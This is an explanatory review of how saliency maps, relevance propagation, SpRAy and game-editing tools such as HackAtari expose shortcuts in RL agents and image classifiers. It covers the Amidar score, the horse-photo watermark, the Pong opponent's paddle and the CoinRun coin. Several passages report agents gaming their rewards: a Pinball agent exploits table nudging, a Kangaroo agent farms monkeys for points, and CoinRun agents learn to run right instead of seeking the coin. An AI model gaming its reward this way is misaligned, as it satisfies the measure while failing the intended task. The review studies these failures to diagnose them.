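The loss of reward shows that the agent's behaviour depended on the score display. It also rules out the possibility that the score affected only the value estimate. After training, an A2C agent picks its actions from the policy output alone, so a change in the value estimate could not have reduced its reward.

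The maps do not show how the agent used the score, partly because the perturbation formula squares the changes in the logits and so loses their direction. For example, if blurring the score changed one hypothetical agent's (left, right) logits by (+1, −1) and another's by (−1, +1), S_π would be 1 for both, even though the score was pushing the first agent to the right and the second to the left.

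The other reason, which also applied to the Sonic timer, is that blurring a number doesn't change it to a different number. An agent that turns left at a score of 40 and right at 400 could have an equally bright display in both cases. The nearly unchanged saliency therefore doesn't mean that the maps malfunctioned. If an agent reads the score at every step, the score should be bright at every step, even when the number is meaningless. The maps had correctly flagged a cue that nobody had planted, but they could not establish how the agent used it.

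The four interventions do not settle that explanation either. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started a trained Amidar agent in its usual position with one stretch of track already filled in. This brought the level slightly closer to completion, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Their agent used a different training method, so the comparison is loose. Still, if Amidar agents perform badly on almost any unfamiliar screen, a score of 3,000 on an empty board may just have been unfamiliar, and the agent need not have been using the score to find its way.

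Showing the agent a score from a different junction could test whether it looks up its moves by score or is merely confused by an unfamiliar screen. Suppose it normally reaches one junction with 60 points and turns left, and reaches another with 90 points and turns right. If a tester sets the display to 90 at the first junction, an agent that uses the score to look up its moves should turn right, but there is no reason to expect that turn from one that is only confused. Atrey and colleagues measured total reward, which drops in both cases.

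### Forty-six claims and three tests

The same paper also reviews how other researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers citing any of four saliency methods, 11 drew conclusions about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also proposed an explanation of the behaviour. Only three claims came with an additional experiment.

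Atrey and colleagues list every claim. One says that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this false. Another says that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly met its target. By contrast, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet right next to it. The agent left the pellet and continued with the moves it had made in training.

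In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues noticed that clearing the first screen of Breakout leads to a second one that differs only in the score, and warned that an agent relying on the score pixels might have trouble there. They suggested training an agent that could not see those pixels, but did not do so. Song and colleagues ran essentially this experiment in Sonic by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle.

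The survey covers the first few years of this research and leaves out some methods designed for particular networks, so the figure of three in 46 may be unfair to later work. To make such claims easier to test, Atrey and colleagues suggest a fixed form that names what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that results. In Breakout, for instance, good agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel. The claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a half-finished tunnel, and that it therefore aims the ball there.

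If the agent had a general idea of tunnels, a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too. But the tunnel became less salient when the experimenters shifted the bricks to the left, and more salient when they shifted them to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. Saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The impression that nearby enemies in Amidar are more salient than distant ones was not supported either. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and object saliency was between −0.063 and 0.039.

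These experiments differ from the blurring that produces a map, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention by what each one changes.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts the claim is about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
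| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player somewhere else |

Blurring distorts the picture without changing the state of the game. The game would never draw the blurred picture, so the network may not respond to it sensibly. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game itself and lets the game draw the new picture, while leaving intact whatever the claim is about. In causality research, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that is meant to change one thing but accidentally changes others, as a thick finger presses two keys. For example, if a tester moves the player to find out whether position matters, the distance to every enemy changes too, which could explain any change in behaviour.

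How an edit is classed depends on the claim being tested as well as on the edit itself. Changing the score in Amidar leaves the tracks, the enemies and the player where they were, so it preserves everything relevant to a claim about how the agent avoids enemies. If the claim is that the agent treats the score as a measure of progress, the same edit changes the concept being tested.

### Where to look next

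Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Exploration is still useful, because a tester can't intervene on everything on the screen, and the Amidar score became a candidate for testing only because it was bright on the map. In another case, Greydanus and colleagues saw from their maps that partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents followed the corridors and ignored the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

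A tool for suggesting hypotheses can still waste a lot of time if it suggests the wrong ones. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, criticize the earlier methods for highlighting features that affect the general outlook, or some other action, instead of the action the agent took. In one chess position, the maps marked White's queen as important because losing a queen is always bad, although it had no part in the move. Their own method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), starts from Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability after the perturbation. It then computes D, a measure of how much the probabilities of the other actions shifted relative to one another, and combines the two:

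K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Saliency is high only if the perturbation reduces the agent's preference for the chosen action and leaves its relative preferences among the other actions unchanged. The cloud in the earlier example would score zero, because Δp is zero. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players puzzles with and without saliency maps for the correct move. The players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map and 72% with SARFA maps, but only 41% with maps by the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25% with object saliency maps.

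Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four games. Four of the methods regularly highlighted the score, but the fifth, SARFA, did not in any of the maps they examined. They attribute this to the score being a good indicator of future reward, which means it affects the estimated value of the situation without favouring one action over another. A bright score on most maps may therefore be harmless, though in Amidar it took the change in the agent's behaviour to show that it was not.

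Huber and colleagues also ran a sanity check, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and tests whether the saliency map changes. The map should change, because a randomized network no longer does what the map is meant to explain. Maps made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the decision most directly. Counting only the chosen action instead of all actions largely fixed this. Another test uncovers a hidden screen, starting with the most salient pixels. No method did well throughout this test, and the ranking of the methods depended on whether black pixels or random noise hid the screen.

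Recent evaluations are just as mixed. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four rewards, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. With SARFA maps, people were right 22.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. With short videos of the agent in similar situations, they were right 53% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the student survey, because recognizing a goal from a single frame is harder than spotting a highlighted hint box, but it suggests that people read things into saliency maps that are not there.

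In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) learned more from the maps by measuring saliency instead of inspecting it visually. They added up the saliency on each object over 50 frames, then altered the objects to see whether the totals predicted the loss of reward. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or a variant of it had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. Recolouring the bricks eliminated nearly all of the first group's reward at some points in training but did not reduce the second group's. Altering the score display and the wall above the bricks, neither of which was very salient, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

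This comparison, which the Amidar experiment lacked, tests both a bright object and a dark one. But it also has a gap, because it seems that only the colour of the score was changed, not the number shown, and an agent that reads the number might have coped with that.

Beylier and colleagues mainly used relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers. When they repeated the measurements in a version of Pong with perturbation and gradient maps, more than 60% of the saliency fell on the empty background, and the agent's displayed score received more than it had under relevance propagation. They suspect spillover from the paddle, which sometimes moves close to the score at the top of the screen, so a blurry map may assign some of the paddle's saliency to the digits. Spillover can't explain the lost reward in Amidar, where the experimenters changed the score itself,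 but it is a reason to doubt that an agent relies on the score when a map highlights it and nobody has tested the effect of changing it.

All of these studies judge saliency maps by indirect evidence, because the true workings of the agent's network are unknown. Maier and colleagues started instead with a system whose workings are completely known, the Atari console. They rebuilt it in software so that gradients can pass through it, and their version exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games. In principle, one can use a saliency method to identify which byte of a game's program is responsible for a pixel, then check the answer. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, and they have not ranked any saliency methods. A method that passes such a test could still fail on a trained network, because the test covers the console and not the agent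 that plays on it.

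## A watermark on horse photographs and a loophole in Atari Pinball: searching many heat maps at once

In Amidar, the score display drew suspicion because it was bright in the heat maps throughout the game. A cue that matters in only some inputs is easier to miss, since a person who looks at a few heat maps may never see it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe such a cue in a well-known set of photographs and a method for finding others by sorting heat maps automatically.

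### The source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that name the objects in a picture. About a fifth of its horse photographs carry a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they came from the same horse-themed website. No one noticed the tag for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the edges and textures in each region of a picture. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. They identified horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%, respectively. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the corner with the tag.

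When the experimenters cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labeled that picture a horse. Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the network's output. The pattern held across the test photographs, where the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, and the network did not.

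The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, because four-fifths of the horse photographs lack it. Many of those photographs show jumping competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to use the tag partly because it learns separate weights for each region of the picture, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. The network, by contrast, had already learned a good representation of horses from ImageNet.

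They call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to the questioners' facial expressions and could answer only when he could see a face.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score f(x) among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score:

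Σ_p R_p = f(x)

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit j in the network passes its relevance R_j down to the units i that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

In the simplest version, z_ij is the activity of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j.

Suppose a tiny network gives a photograph a horse score of 6, with 4 coming from unit A and 2 from unit B. The tag supplies three-quarters of A's input and one-quarter of B's, and the horse's head supplies the rest. The tag's relevance is then ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5, and the head's is 2.5.

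For an agent playing Breakout, relevance maps highlighted the ball and the tunnel through the bricks. Gradient saliency maps were brightest around the ball instead of on it, and they did not highlight the tunnel.

However, the shares depend on the rule for dividing them. Black pixels have the value zero, so the simplest rule could never assign relevance to the black background of an Atari game. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule for the lowest layer, based only on the weights. A pixel's share of the score also doesn't measure what would happen without that pixel, so they still had to cut and paste the tag.

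### The Pinball agent

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a DQN agent that plays Video Pinball better than humans. Late in training, its heat maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer included the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. Recordings of those games showed that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table. It sent the ball through a passage at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball, then moved it to the top left and ran it over a scoring switch repeatedly. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game with a "tilt" penalty, but the Atari version allows this much nudging.

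Only the horse classifier relied on an artifact, and it is not an agent. The Pinball agent earned real reward by exploiting a glitch, and it responded to the ball and the switches, which do determine the right nudge. This is specification gaming, and the remedy is to change the tilt rule rather than hide part of the screen.

A count of the agent's button presses would have shown immediately that the agent was neglecting the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that noticing this by watching would take many more games, and they may be right.

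The maps also highlighted a row of icons that shows how many times the ball has gone through the top-right passage. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the agent used the icons to track its progress. If so, it had good reason to, because the fourth pass is the last one that earns an extra ball.

### Sorting the heat maps

Studying heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups them by similarity:

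1. Compute a relevance map for every input of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, for example 20 × 20, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the gaps described below to estimate how many groups there are, then have a person inspect the unusual ones.

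The third step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The method computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a nonzero solution v. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

For example, four maps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs into a chain, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, called eigengaps, using a normalized version of L.

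For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated the horse photographs into four groups. In one group, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

This method can find the tag even if nobody suspects it. If a classifier keeps using the same spot, the relevance maps resemble one another there and form a group. Grouping the photographs themselves did not isolate the tagged ones, because the tag covers few pixels and the similarities mostly reflected scenery and colour. A relevance map leaves out most of what the classifier did not use, so a small mark can dominate it.

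SpRAy then revealed a cue that the researchers had missed when they looked through the neural network's heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. The gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes were unusually large, and in one small group of maps the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aeroplane in flight, the padding produced smooth bands of blue.

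To check, they replaced the padding. Random noise in the bands lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without an aeroplane, sky-blue bands raised the score. The network still depended mainly on the aeroplane itself, but although it had ignored the horse tag, it had learned an artifact that its own developers had introduced.

SpRAy can still miss a cue that a model uses on almost every input or one that changes position. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats by the water beneath them in almost every picture, and this was clearest in the average of all its boat heat maps. An agent that read a scoreboard at every step would likewise produce no unusual group of maps. A watermark that appeared in a different place each time might not form a group either, since the tag on the horse photographs split into two groups just because some pictures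 were upright and others wide.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran SpRAy on about 95 seconds of play in Breakout and in Pinball. The groups it found corresponded to phases of the game, such as before and after the agent dug its tunnel. A separate group is therefore not necessarily a fault, and someone who knows the task has to judge it.

### Attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues, who recoloured the bricks in Breakout, start from a list of objects instead. Their attention profile records how much relevance falls on each object, and they recompute it throughout training:

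h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here x runs over N = 50 game frames, and k runs over the units in the network's last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the relevance. R_k is the relevance of unit k to the output, and R_o⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of unit k's relevance map that falls on object o.

In Breakout, relevance moved away from the bricks and score display and towards the ball and paddle before the agents' results noticeably improved. It later returned to the bricks in DQN and a variant of it, the two methods that failed when the bricks changed colour. The harmless change to the score display and wall altered a similar number of pixels, so the amount of change alone does not explain the failures.

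In their own versions of Pong, the heat maps first highlighted the displayed scores, then the ball, and finally the agent's own paddle, at about the time the agent began to play well. An early reliance on the score can therefore fade with training, and a profile of the finished agent would not show it.

Researchers can also use this measure to compare an agent's senses. In one task, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received a camera image and proprioception, its sense of joint position and muscle activity. More relevance fell on proprioception than on vision. Since the buttons never moved, the agent could press them without looking at them. When Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm, significantly more relevance fell on the buttons (p = 0.009).

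They interpret the first result as overfitting to a redundant channel. But proprioception is not an artifact, because the right movement depends on where the arm is. If the agents trained with fixed buttons have a fault, it is that they neglect the buttons' position, which is relevant but never varied in their training. The evidence is also indirect. The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the others, so some of the difference in relevance may arise because the moving-button agents had learned the task poorly. A more direct test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones.

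Profiles also require someone to define the objects in advance. A profile of only "horse", "rider" and "hurdle" would have left out the source tag. SpRAy is therefore better for discovering a cue, while a profile can be used to track a known cue through training.

### Logos and overlays in training videos

Agents that learn from internet video also encounter watermarks. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI agent to play Minecraft by behavioural cloning from online videos. The videos did not include the players' key presses, so a second network inferred each action from the frames before and after it.

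Many of the videos had channel logos, watermarks or a picture of the player's face on top of the game. A logo identifies the channel, so like the horse tag, it could help predict the player's next action if that channel's players have particular habits. The logo is absent when the agent plays the game.

Baker and colleagues paid workers to sort 8,800 frames into clean footage of the standard survival mode, survival footage with additions such as logos, and everything else. A classifier trained on these labels then helped reduce about 270,000 hours of video to 70,000. The reduction doesn't show how common logos were, because the filter also rejected other game modes. The filtered footage still shows the game's own health, hunger and item bars, which a player needs.

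They expected that an agent trained on the unfiltered videos would probably still play well, given enough data and computing power, and said that they filtered for simplicity and to save computation. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *NitroGen*. They trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, using videos that include a small picture of a game controller with the pressed buttons shown. They read the actions from this picture, then masked it so that the agent could not do the same. The unmasked picture would have been much like the hint boxes that Greydanus and colleagues planted. Live chats, subscribe prompts and progress trackers stayed in, and the agent still completed a fair share of tasks in many games. These overlays therefore did not prevent learning, but they may still have harmed it, since there was no second agent trained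 on clean video for comparison.

Shen, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Game2World Engine*, did make a controlled comparison, but with a model that generates video. They took 5,442 clips without overlays, added overlays to a copy of each, and trained the same model separately on each set. An automatic judge rated the motion in the generated videos at −0.298 after clean training and −0.367 after training with overlays, which they report as an 18.8% improvement from using clean clips. The overall scores were 0.068 and −0.009, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the judge penalizing overlays that the model had learned to draw, and the experiment did not test how an agent chooses actions.

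Removing overlays from real footage has been difficult. Shen and colleagues trained a removal model on artificial overlays, and on real clips it left 40% to 50% of the elements untouched when it had no clean reference image. In *GameScrub*, Qazi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their model on real recordings, and it removed 90%. Such thorough cleaning could harm an agent's training because it also erases health bars and maps.

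Moving distractions reduce the performance of agents that learn from video without recorded actions. In one common method, a network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network uses the code and the first frame to predict the second frame. The code then stands in for the missing action. If the background also moves, the code has to describe that motion too. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated walking and running, and measured results as a fraction of an expert's. Moving backgrounds, camera shake and colour changes reduced the standard method's result from 0.236 to 0.076. Counting prediction errors only on the pixels of the agent's body raised it to 0.358.

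Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) instead supply the true actions for a small part of the data while the code is being learned, in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. In Fechner and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 0.566 with the same distractions. Neither study included logos. A fixed logo should matter little at this stage because it does not change between frames, but a scrolling chat or a video of the player's face could have the same effect as a moving background.

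## The opponent's paddle in Pong and the coin in CoinRun: changing the game to expose the cue

The watermarks, logos and score displays described so far lie outside the action, so a tester can cover them without changing the game. But in the Atari game Pong, agents came to rely on the opponent's paddle, which is part of the game. Two players, each with a paddle on one side of the screen, hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. The first to 21 points wins, and researchers report the difference between the two scores, which ranges from −21 to 21.

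The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the paddle and the ball are nearly always at about the same height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore meet the ball by copying the opponent's height. The opponent's paddle is an artifact for this purpose, because the ball's path alone determines where the agent's paddle should be, but it is not an artifact for aiming, since the best shot may depend on where the opponent is.

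### Reading the shortcut from a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), choose an action in stages:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
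3. A small neural network, trained with PPO, chooses an action from these numbers.
4. After training, a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, replaces the network and imitates its choices.

In Pong, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers looked closely at the opponent only after seeing this, and discovered that it follows the ball. They suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes it a less reliable cue.

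To check, they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that learn from pixels fell to about the level of random play. Yet saliency maps of the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch. The maps may still have been accurate, because an agent could use the ball's horizontal position for timing and the opponent's paddle for height, and the maps would then highlight all three objects.

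The experimenters fixed this simply by deleting the opponent from the object list before training. The resulting agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents with the full list, and they also played well against the invisible opponent. The agents therefore did not need to see the opponent, even to aim, because steep shots are hard for it to reach wherever it stands.

Another remedy was to leave the opponent in the list and reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. An untrained agent normally needs about 2,200 steps to win a point by luck. The extra reward made winning shots 2.7 times as frequent early in training, and Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent.

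### Editing the game's memory

An agent that learns from pixels has no object list to edit, so the tester has to change the game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built a tool for this called HackAtari (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game is running.

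Its Pong variation, LazyEnemy, reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball travels towards the agent, the tool keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball back, then moves as usual. The screen looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

The researchers took agents that had been trained on the ordinary game for 200 million frames and tested them without further training. MDQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is a training method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

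| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

A DQN agent that had been winning by about 21 to 2 now lost by about 21 to 6, against an opponent that was doing less. To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues compute a relative change:

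change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the variation. In Pong, the change is −86% for DQN, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

HackAtari offers 224 variations of 33 games, and the researchers tested the agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping every car reduced DQN's score from 27 to 0 but raised IMPALA's from 33 to 35. In Boxing, painting the agent's boxer red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other methods did worse. Delfosse and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA that might explain its better results, but they did not test these features separately.

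### Harder games and unfamiliar games

An agent's score can fall in a changed game just because the new game is harder. Earlier tests often made the game harder, so they could not rule this out. Delfosse and colleagues mostly simplified the games, and ran an online study to check that people could cope with the changes. The paper's main description gives the number of participants as 128, but other passages give 134 and 160. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 with scores recorded, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in one where police cars chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

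This is good evidence that the variations as a group are no harder, because a task that beginners find easier should not defeat an expert. The evidence is weaker for any single game. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In Pong, the 95% intervals for people's scores overlap heavily, at −18 to −10 before the change and −17 to −6 after it. The rule itself is a better reason to think LazyEnemy is no harder, because an opponent that stands still until the agent hits the ball starts each return later.

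Some of the large drops don't involve a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. In the SCoBots study, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay there and punch. HackAtari's simplified version removes the monkeys, and with them the agent's source of points, so PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0. The agent had learned to do what was rewarded, so the fault is in the reward, as with the nudging in Pinball.

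Even when a changed game is no harder, an agent may do badly because the change is unfamiliar. A red boxer is no harder to control than a white one, but a network that has never seen a red boxer may fail to recognize it, much as the Amidar agent did badly when one stretch of track was already filled in. This is less of a problem for LazyEnemy because every object keeps its usual appearance. But during training the agent hardly ever saw the ball near the bottom of the screen with the opponent near the top, so it might play badly there even if it didn't use the opponent to locate the ball.

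As in Amidar, total scores don't show whether an agent is using a shortcut or is merely confused. A tester could distinguish the two by freezing the opponent near the top while the ball approaches near the bottom. An agent that copies the opponent should then move up. For SCoBots, the decision tree already provides evidence of the shortcut, because it shows which comparison produced the move. For pixel agents, the only evidence is that they fail in the same two variations.

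Results for agents that work from object lists also fit the shortcut explanation. An agent whose list included the opponent scored 19 in ordinary Pong and −20 in LazyEnemy. A SCoBots agent scored 16 and 17 respectively, as we would expect if its list left out the opponent.

### Hiding the background

Covering the scoreboard helped a little in Sonic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called OCCAM (object-centric attention via masking), which covers everything except the objects. A detector draws a box around each object, and the program blacks out the rest of the frame. Object masks keep the picture inside each box, binary masks fill every box with white, class masks give each kind of object its own shade, and planes put each kind of object in a separate image.

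None of these can remove the cue in Pong, because the opponent's paddle is itself an object. It stays visible in every version, and its height predicts the ball's height as well as before. One would therefore expect masked agents to take the same shortcut, but they took it much less:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | Not given |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
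| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the kind of network the agents used, which processes neighbouring parts of an image together. The ball touches the agent's paddle, so such a network may connect those two more easily than it connects the agent's paddle with the opponent's, on the far side of the screen. This explanation is incomplete, because the agents that saw ordinary pixels also had this kind of network. The mask must have contributed too, but it is unclear how, since Pong's background is almost plain.

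The masked agents probably didn't ignore the opponent completely. They played perfectly when it was invisible, so they could play using only the ball, but three of the four versions dropped to scores between 8 and 12 when it was visible and standing still. The 95% intervals are wide (−2 to 20 for binary masks), so only some of the trained agents may have relied on the opponent.

The ranking of the masks is also uncertain. In the HackAtari tests, where the game sometimes randomly repeated the agent's previous action, agents using object masks scored 12 in LazyEnemy and those using planes scored 17. The benefit of masking also does not extend reliably to other games. Masks protected agents well against colour changes, but in Freeway the masked agents' scores dropped sharply when the cars behaved differently. Masking is therefore a sound way to remove a background cue, but when the cue is an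 object, deleting it, as in SCoBots, is more dependable.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game like a much simpler Sonic. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on any number of layouts and can't succeed by memorizing one route, but the coin is always at the end of the level.

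In 2020, a group of researchers looked inside a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. They wanted to know which objects affected its value estimate, V. For the activity a of a hidden layer in the network, they computed

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇V(αa) dα

This method raises the layer's activity gradually from zero (α = 0) to its actual level (α = 1) and adds up each unit's effect on V along the way. The researchers then grouped units with similar attributions into features. One feature responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised V and hazards usually lowered it, so the agent appeared to understand the game.

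They went further than most saliency studies by testing their interpretation. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to a feature, multiplying the activity by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part along v and leaves the rest. They built this multiplication into the network's weights to blind the agent to one kind of hazard, then ran it on 10,000 levels. Without the buzzsaw feature, buzzsaws ended 12.76% of attempts instead of 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. Without the feature for enemies moving left, those enemies ended 4.69% instead of 0.16%. The blindness was only partial, because making the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself raised their share to 32.20%. The agent evidently had other ways of detecting them.

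These edits confirmed what the hazard features did, but the group did not report the same edit for coins. If an agent blinded to coins had still finished nearly every level, we would know that it did not need to see them, but not what it followed instead.

The attribution maps alone could not show where the agent would go if the coin and the wall were in different places. The researchers pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the sight of the end ought to raise V by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the wall and −1% for the coin, with much the same result. The maps show only how one network happened to divide the credit.

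### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The team also ran the agent from the 2020 attribution work on the altered levels, and it behaved the same way. On those levels, the attribution tool generally stopped showing coins as raising the value estimate, so it could reveal the fault, but only after someone had moved the coin.

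An agent may collect a moved coin only because the coin lies in its path, so the collection rate alone is a poor measure of whether it is seeking the coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, while a program that switched at random between moving right and two variants of that move, one of them a jump, got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

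Langosco and colleagues then compared the agent's value estimate on 950 images with and without a coin to find out what it was following. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimate was much higher near the end of the level. Their gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so they concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin to the value estimate.

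To see whether the policy was also heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going right and passed through. The value estimate depended on the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Attribution for one output can therefore be misleading about the other, even when both share most of a network. A tester looking for a cue to mask might also have found nothing, because "right" is a direction and not something on the screen.

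### Moving the coin in a few training levels

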